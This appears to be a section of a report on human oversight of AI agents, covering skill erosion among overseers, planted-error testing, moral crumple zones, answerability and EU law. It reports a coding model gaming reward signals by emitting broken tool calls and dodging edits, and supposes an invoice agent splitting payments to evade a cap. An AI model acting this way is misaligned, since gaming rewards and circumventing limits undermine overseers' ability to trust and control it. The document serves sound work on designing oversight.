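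Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. A company can therefore use their list to identify what its clerk lacks, but it has to measure whether the clerk catches enough errors.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can undermine the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Operators had learned the skills for both tasks by running the plant by hand, which they no longer did.

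Operators who only monitor an automated plant could lose three things. The first is manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after years of only watching may overshoot as an inexperienced one does. The second is knowledge of the process, because people recall best what they use often and learn a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. The third is a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but someone called in during an emergency has no time to do so.

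Bainbridge doubted that operators could even do the monitoring, because she, like Cummings, thought people could sustain attention for only about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

She also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills from manual work that operators of her day still relied on. The most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because people have the fewest occasions to intervene in them.

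Clerks in an accounts office don't need manual dexterity, and they can usually hold a payment while they read the file, but the point about knowledge still applies to them. If the agent gets one invoice in 20 wrong, a clerk who handles 200 a week has ten errors a week to learn from, but only one every five weeks if the error rate is one in 1,000. A clerk hired after the office started using the agent may never have matched an invoice themselves.

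*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case at an accounting firm. The firm's accountants had relied for years on software that automated one process. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated program, they could no longer perform the process. One accountant explained that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

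Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which relying on software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to the task, their own competence and the output, and then rely on the software even more. Workers and managers may both fail to notice. A case study of one firm can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a company shouldn't count on its staff to report that they are losing a skill.

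### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's case

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge an agent's requests, follow its plan and anticipate harm while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People cope by approving quickly and trusting fluent explanations. That gives them less practice in weighing evidence, so their judgement weakens and they depend on these shortcuts even more.

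Mitchell and colleagues add a loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers can train an agent on its users' responses:

1. A tired user approves a plan without reading it properly.
2. The developer's system records the approval as a success.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
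4. Users find these even easier to approve without thinking.

No developer has to intend this. It can happen whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the work.

Parts of the loop that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential" already exist. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains the model behind its coding agent by reinforcement learning, turning users' responses into rewards that the model learns from. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one test, this training made the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe similar training for Cursor's code-suggestion model, based on which suggestions users accept or reject.

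The coding model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model deliberately produced broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems, the second after its monitoring showed that the model was editing less.

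These cases show that a model can game rewards taken from real use. They don't show that careless approvals made the model harder to oversee, and the second fault produced more questions for users. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, so an attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report. That works for faults users notice, but the loop involves faults they miss.

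### What researchers have measured

The argument combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People miss more in long sessions | Measured, but by comparing different people |
| Using AI briefly lowers unaided performance straight afterwards | Measured in randomised trials |
| Using AI for months lowers an established skill | Measured in medicine, with conflicting results |
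| Overseeing agents for months makes people worse at catching their errors | Inferred |
| Developers train agents on users' responses | Documented at Cursor |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Inferred |

The best evidence on brief AI use comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. About half could use an AI assistant for a series of problems, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more alone. The others worked without AI throughout.

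| Task | Correct after losing the AI | Correct without ever having it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand and found a smaller gap. Participants in that experiment who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 per cent right, compared with 76 per cent for those who said they had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these two groups may partly explain their results, though their screening scores were similar.

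The people who got answers from the AI probably missed the practice that the others had, or became less willing to make an effort, since ten minutes with an AI can't make an adult forget fractions. Their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Other experiments also suggest that how people use AI help matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's later skill at logic puzzles was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked the AI. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers given AI access while learning an unfamiliar software library mastered it less well than those without it. According to *Brainrot* (2026), they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, skills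 that a reviewer of an agent's code needs. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results don't establish lasting skill loss, and cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later decline.

The most discussed evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

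*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published criticisms. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was significant.

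The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian trial's 95 per cent interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. That would help little in an accounts office where the agent keeps running, because the clerk, like the Polish doctors, would still be working with AI.

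Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) explains why such a group matters. It defines deskilling as making worse decisions without AI help than the same people would have made if they had never had it. A doctor's earlier results are only a rough substitute for this comparison, because skills and patients also change for other reasons.

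So it is reasonable to expect some skills to fade without practice, but none of these studies measured how many errors people caught while supervising agents for months. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The existing evidence is enough to justify cheap precautions, and a company can use its own measurements to find out whether it needs expensive ones.

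### Objections to the case

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. They also cite users' reports of declining attention, and argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between agents and search engines may make adapting harder, but it doesn't explain why users should fail to adapt. The Norwegian trial is also better evidence than self-reports, and it weakly supports the view that users will adapt.

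Another objection is that people mainly need better explanations and records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reader may not use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or bias the reader. A display also can't shorten a session that has gone on too long or give the reviewer expertise they lack. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support this reply, because their clearer display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more.

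A third group expects alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) to remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that no agent can fully satisfy users who want conflicting things. They add that training on people's preferences will reward the wrong behaviour if those people have stopped checking. They therefore recommend that developers compare approvals with independent measures of how good the oversight was.

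The objection is partly right. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, the company should drop reviews that no longer find anything. But the company has to measure errors to know when that has happened, and even a perfectly aligned agent lacks information from a phone call that nobody recorded.

### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, mostly from research on earlier kinds of automation. They recommend combining several, but have not tested the combination on people who oversee agents.

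One method is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. The clerk would write down how to settle the query about the 20 extra boxes, and only then see the agent's proposal. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score pulls the judge's estimate upwards and makes evidence that fits it more noticeable. The company could also use the written record to see how often the agent's proposal changes the clerk's mind. But the clerk has to make the whole decision unaided, and people tend to like such systems less. The method therefore suits only the few disputes that the clerk has to think through anyway.

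Reviewing an agent's actions in batches takes less effort than reviewing them one at a time. For example, the agent could present all of one supplier's invoices together. Because one careless click can release a whole batch, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second reviewer for consequential actions.

Breaks and rotation address fatigue. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2 per cent fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. The company could rotate the people who check simple payments but leave each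 supplier dispute with one person who knows the file.

Regular practice without the agent is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's concern. She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The clerk could match ten randomly chosen invoices by hand each week. At five minutes each, this takes 50 minutes a week, or about 43 hours a year. Comparing the clerk's results with the agent's would also check a small sample of the agent's work. Ten is a guess, because there is no good evidence on how much practice is enough. New staff would need far more, and could learn on old invoices whose correct matches the company already knows.

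### Planted errors and other measures

The company can measure how many errors the clerk catches by planting some. Many airports do this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. For the invoice agent, it might work like this:

1. Someone other than the clerk collects mistakes that the agent has made before and builds similar ones into copies of ordinary invoices.
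2. The software mixes these into the clerk's queue and blocks the payment whatever the clerk decides.
3. It then tells the clerk that the invoice was a test and shows the error.
4. The company counts how many planted errors the clerk caught and how many good invoices the clerk refused.

As with the automated checks, the first count means little without the second. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is an incorrect amount, the test won't show whether the clerk would notice a forged bank account.

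*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative set of test images and enough pooled results for statistical analysis. A small number of results gives only a rough estimate of how many errors someone catches. If the clerk catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. At five planted errors a week, it takes 20 weeks to reach 100.

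Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The company can reduce the risk of losing the clerk's trust by saying in advance that some errors are tests and revealing each test straight away, so that the clerk doesn't blame the agent for it.

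The same method can test the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted, to see whether it admits that it can't.

They also propose tracking how people review. These records cost little to collect, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Change in the records | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level | The clerk has stopped reading | The clerk has learned the suppliers' habits |
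| The clerk refuses fewer payments | The clerk gives in to the agent | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| The clerk opens fewer documents for large payments | The clerk has stopped checking | The prompt now shows the relevant facts |

Planted errors can help tell these apart. If reviews have halved in length but the clerk catches as many planted errors as before, there is little reason to worry. Asking the clerk how sure they feel is a poor substitute, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident in code whose defects they had missed.

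### Watching the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer that collects review times to prevent fatigue could later use them to decide promotions. The measures can also stop working once people have a reason to improve their scores, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the company rewards long reviews, the clerk can leave an invoice open without reading it. If it rewards refusals, the clerk may refuse valid invoices, and suppliers will be paid late.

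Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can improve or weaken oversight. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but they may also feel more stressed. Someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful payment through to avoid writing one.

Mitchell and colleagues leave the right balance to further research. A cautious company could pool results for the whole team, which is enough to decide how long sessions should last or to find out which errors people miss. Pooling also gives a reliable figure sooner, since four clerks who each get five planted errors a week will together reach 100 in five weeks. But pooled results can hide one clerk who has stopped reading, so each clerk could see their own results privately. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Before collecting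 any data, the company should agree with staff how it may use the results, who can see them and when it will delete them.

### A comparison for 1,000 payments

The company also has to decide how to allocate its reviewers' time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are faulty. The figures below are illustrative, though the 15 per cent catch rate is close to the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

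| Arrangement | Time | Faulty payments caught | Faulty payments let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves all 1,000, at one minute each, and catches 15% of the faulty ones | 16.7 hours | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Software flags 50, including 8 faulty ones; a person spends ten minutes on each and catches 75% | 8.3 hours | 6 | 4 |

In the second arrangement, the person misses two of the faulty payments the software flagged and never sees the two it didn't flag. The company still stops four times as many faulty payments in half the time.

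The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the software flagged only 2 of the 10 faulty payments, the reviewer would catch 1.5 on average, the same as someone who had to approve every payment. If people who had to approve every payment caught 60 per cent of the faulty ones, as in Yan's experiment, both arrangements would stop six. The 75 per cent is the least certain figure, because a reviewer with ten minutes may not use them well. The company could measure its own rate by planting errors among the flagged payments.

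The time saved is enough to audit 100 of the 950 unflagged payments at five minutes each. Only two of the 950 are faulty, so the audit has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Its main use is to estimate how many errors the software misses, but the company would need to combine several audits to get a useful estimate. If the auditor recognised every fault and found none in the 100, there could still be up to about 26 among the 950, at 95 per cent confidence.

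If the clerk works out what each of the 100 payments should have been before seeing what the agent paid, the 8.3 hours of auditing also provide practice without the agent, on ordinary invoices that the software would never flag.

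## Giving each person authority and responsibility

A clerk who recognises a bad payment needs the authority to stop it, and someone must be responsible for any that get through. If a company assigns responsibility without authority, the person nearest the agent can be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to mean a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system at that person's expense.

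One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, so more water drained away. The backup supply didn't help, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for those valves, and the operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps.

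Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the designers had not given them the readings they needed, and the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the car failed, was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of waiting for a rare failure, which makes inattention likely.

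Passi and Singh think that users of AI agents are at risk of the same treatment. They point to OpenAI's announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, which told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission for consequential actions and they could interrupt it. Every position around a run can create a similar gap between a person's apparent control and their real control:

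| Position | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | The manager approved all 190 payments | The manager had five minutes, or under two seconds for each |
| Watching the run | The clerk was on duty with a stop button | The alert appeared after the bank had sent the money |
| Reviewing afterwards | The clerk signed off the week's payments | The clerk could only ask for the money back |
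| Setting limits | The manager set a weekly cap | The software ignored the cap and gave no warning |

Elish's cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. A company can still check its own arrangements by asking what each person could have seen and changed before the harm.

### Two conditions of meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in 2018, called meaningful human control. Baum and colleagues build on its two conditions:

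- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour changes with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a contractor configures the invoice agent well and then leaves. The agent still stays within every limit, so it meets the tracking condition, but nobody at the company understands it well enough to answer for it. In the opposite case, the finance manager understands the agent and accepts responsibility, but the agent splits large invoices to get around the cap.

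The tracking condition also depends on which reasons count. A manager might want to pay small suppliers late to make the quarter's cash position look better, and an agent that did so would be tracking what the manager wants. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons must really count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. But some of those reasons may apply to everybody. If everyone has a reason to treat suppliers fairly, we can't tell from the agent's fairness whose reasons it is tracking, and therefore who is responsible.

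Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The finance manager's job requires keeping suppliers' prices confidential, so an agent that keeps them confidential is tracking the manager's reasons. They accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody holds such a role. If a company gives nobody the job of setting the agent's limits, it can't use this account to work out who is responsible.

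### Answering without being at fault

Philosophers have long worried about a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm but nobody had enough control or foresight to be responsible. Baum and colleagues think that whoever sets an agent's agenda should answer for such harm even if they are not at fault. They call this strict moral answerability, a concept from co-author Kiener's earlier work.

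People are answerable if others can legitimately demand an explanation and justification from them. Being answerable doesn't imply blame. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

Suppose the invoice agent confuses a sole trader with a company of the same name that is in a dispute, and holds her payment for three weeks. The manager wrote a sensible agenda and reviewed it every month, and nothing like this had happened before. Baum and colleagues would still have the manager answer to the trader. Their argument has three main steps:

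1. A role brings a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, as a driver must guard against collisions.
2. Someone who delegates work to an agent fulfils this duty by writing the agenda, checking how the agent behaves and revising the agenda.
3. Fulfilling the duty doesn't end it. If the harm happens anyway, the people affected can demand an account.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to the third step. On his view, people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the manager had another kind of opportunity. The manager couldn't have prevented this particular mix-up as it happened, but had earlier chances to take precautions against harm of this type.

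Whether Kiener's reply works depends on how broadly we describe the harm. Any finance manager can take precautions against late payments in general, for instance by having someone look at every payment the agent has held for a week. Preparing for two suppliers with the same name is much harder. The more novel the harm, the broader the description has to be for the reply to work.

The manager can answer with a justification, denying any fault, for example by showing that the agenda was adequate. They can offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have covered the case but showing that they couldn't reasonably have known. They can also show that the agent didn't cause the delay, or that preventing it was outside their role. If none of these answers is true, they can at least acknowledge the harm or apologise. The trader is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the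 agent confused the two names.

A careless manager can also be blamed, and the provider has to answer for software that fails to apply a sound agenda. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to share out, so the manager and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open the separate question of who has to pay compensation.

Their account covers only a single principal, so it also doesn't establish who is accountable when several people have set an agent's limits, as is usual in a company.

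### The objection from moral luck

Suppose two companies adopt the same agenda, but only one of them has two suppliers with the same name. That company's manager has to explain a harmful mistake, while the other manager, who took no more care, doesn't. Philosophers call this moral luck because how we judge people depends partly on things they don't control.

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. When a person sets the limits in advance, luck affects whether those limits suit the cases that come up. People may then treat bad luck as a fault, going from "the agenda didn't cover this" to "the agenda was inadequate". Baum and colleagues respond that the manager is answerable however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether the manager can give a justification or an excuse. An excuse protects someone who couldn't have anticipated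 the problem. They add that accepting some luck is part of taking on any role.

This response works less well in practice than in theory. Nobody asks the lucky manager for an explanation, and a manager who has to explain three failures in a year may miss a promotion even if every explanation is good. The company can reduce the effect of luck by recording why the manager chose each limit, so that others can judge the choice by what the manager knew at the time. It can also review agendas that haven't caused any trouble.

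Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that an employer may restrict what a principal can write in the agenda. If the finance director won't let the manager lower the price tolerance, the director should answer for the resulting overcharges. Otherwise, strict answerability would itself make the manager a moral crumple zone.

### When the user is also the overseer

Baum and Laux use the term "role duality" for a person who both takes part in a process and oversees it. The sample agenda creates this problem, because the clerk answers the agent's questions all week and then reads a sample of traces on Friday. Suppose that on Tuesday the clerk wrongly tells the agent that the company ordered 120 boxes. The trace shows that the agent asked a sensible question and followed the answer. The clerk believed the wrong number on Tuesday and has little reason to check it on Friday, so they are unlikely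 to spot the mistake.

Most people who use agents are in a similar position. Someone who gives a coding agent a task before a deadline wants the task finished, but is also the person who should stop the agent if something looks wrong. Baum and Laux list conflicts of interest and automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) among the dangers.

These are reasons to give the two roles to different people. Accounts offices often do this already, by not letting the person who adds a supplier to the system approve payments to it.

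A separate overseer can also lose their independence over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a system that warns when patients are in danger. After long use, the clinician has learned to see risk in the system's terms, even when overriding it. To detect this, Baum and Laux would ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently. A clerk who interprets a discrepancy using only the agent's categories might fail this test, but one who checks the order and the warehouse log would pass.

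Separation has drawbacks, because a colleague from another team knows less about the suppliers and a small company may have nobody else to ask. When the roles can't be fully separate, Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the conflict, though they don't claim that either removes it. One is to add layers, so that the clerk handles individual cases, someone else looks for patterns across cases, and a third person checks that everyone follows the rules. The other is to have the software point out when the person's judgement contradicts independent evidence, for instance by showing the clerk's answer about the boxes next to the original order.

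The invoice company could start by having a colleague review only the cases that the clerk decided. If the clerk answers 15 of the agent's questions a week and the colleague checks five of them at five minutes each, the review takes 25 minutes a week. The clerk can keep reviewing the payments that the agent handled alone.

### Dividing the duties

Passi and Singh address their recommendations to companies that build or deploy agents. They argue that users are necessary to oversight but shouldn't be responsible for supervising a system that nobody designed to be supervised.

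- **The provider** should make results traceable, offer settings that limit the agent, explain what each one does, and select the information that a particular user needs instead of displaying everything.
- **The deployer** should secure access to the logs and the right to an independent assessment before it adopts the agent. It should give overseers time, training and authority, and specify who can halt a run, revoke the agent's credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result.
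- **The user** needs clear controls and a way to object to results. What remains for the user is to use these and to report failures.

The deployer should also define in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would include failures of method as well as security breaches. If the invoice agent pays the right rent only because it copied last month's figure, the clerk should report that even though the company lost nothing.

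For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

| Matter | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the agent | Finance director | Finance director | Finance director |
| The agenda and its limits | Finance manager | Finance director | Finance manager |
| Payments up to €5,000 | Agent, within the manager's limits | Clerk or manager | Finance manager |
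| Payments above €5,000 | Finance manager | Clerk, until the bank sends the money | Finance manager |
| Discrepancies and disputed deliveries | Clerk | Finance manager | Clerk |
| New bank details | Finance manager, after the clerk phones the supplier | Clerk or manager | Clerk for the call, manager for the approval |
| The agent's access to the bank and the mailbox | IT administrator | IT administrator, by revoking its credentials | IT administrator |
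| How the software applies the limits | Provider | IT administrator, by switching the agent off | Provider |
| Review of the clerk's decisions | Colleague from another team | Colleague, by holding related payments | Colleague |

Each person in the last column, or limits they set, should also appear in one of the two columns before it. A row that breaks this rule describes a moral crumple zone. For example, if the manager had to answer for how the software applies the limits, they would take the blame for code that only the provider can change.

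The table also has to work in daily operation. The clerk must be able to hold a payment without asking first, and someone else must be able to approve large payments when the manager is away. The provider's entry means little unless the contract requires the provider to hand over records and explain failures.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues set out, an overseer must be able to:

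- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Under the EU AI Act, oversight measures for a high-risk system must suit its risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

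As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, dates also listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules will cover most systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

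Paying suppliers isn't one of the uses in Annex III, so Article 14 probably won't cover the invoice agent, though it would cover an agent that screens job applicants. Whatever the risk, companies that use AI already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

Baum and colleagues argue that setting and revising an agenda can help satisfy Article 14, because escalation triggers bring in a person when someone needs to intervene. But under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and it is still unclear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

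Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suppose an agent rejects job applicants, but each rejection goes out only after a recruiter clicks "approve", and the recruiter approves 300 in ten minutes. Article 22, read literally, may not apply, because a person took part in every decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would still require that someone be able to recognise and reverse a bad rejection, and a recruiter who spends two seconds on each one can't do that reliably.

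Baum and Laux use this difference to argue that an overseer with real power to intervene can protect people better than a compulsory sign-off. Conversely, a recruiter who monitors the agent closely and reverses its mistakes might satisfy Article 14, but rejections sent without anyone's involvement could still breach Article 22.

Having a person merely rubber-stamp decisions is risky even under Article 22. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities say that a token gesture isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so adding a person at a later step may not exempt the earlier one from Article 22.

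Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance, making people meaningfully accountable by defining checkpoints that need their approval, adding technical controls, and informing and training users. It isn't restricted to high-risk uses, so a company with an invoice agent could follow it too.

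Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a proposed US law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is still a discussion draft, so the clause may change. If it became law, a supplier that the invoice agent harmed might have a claim against the model's developer. But the developer could pay compensation without explaining what happened, so the supplier would still need an explanation from the finance manager.
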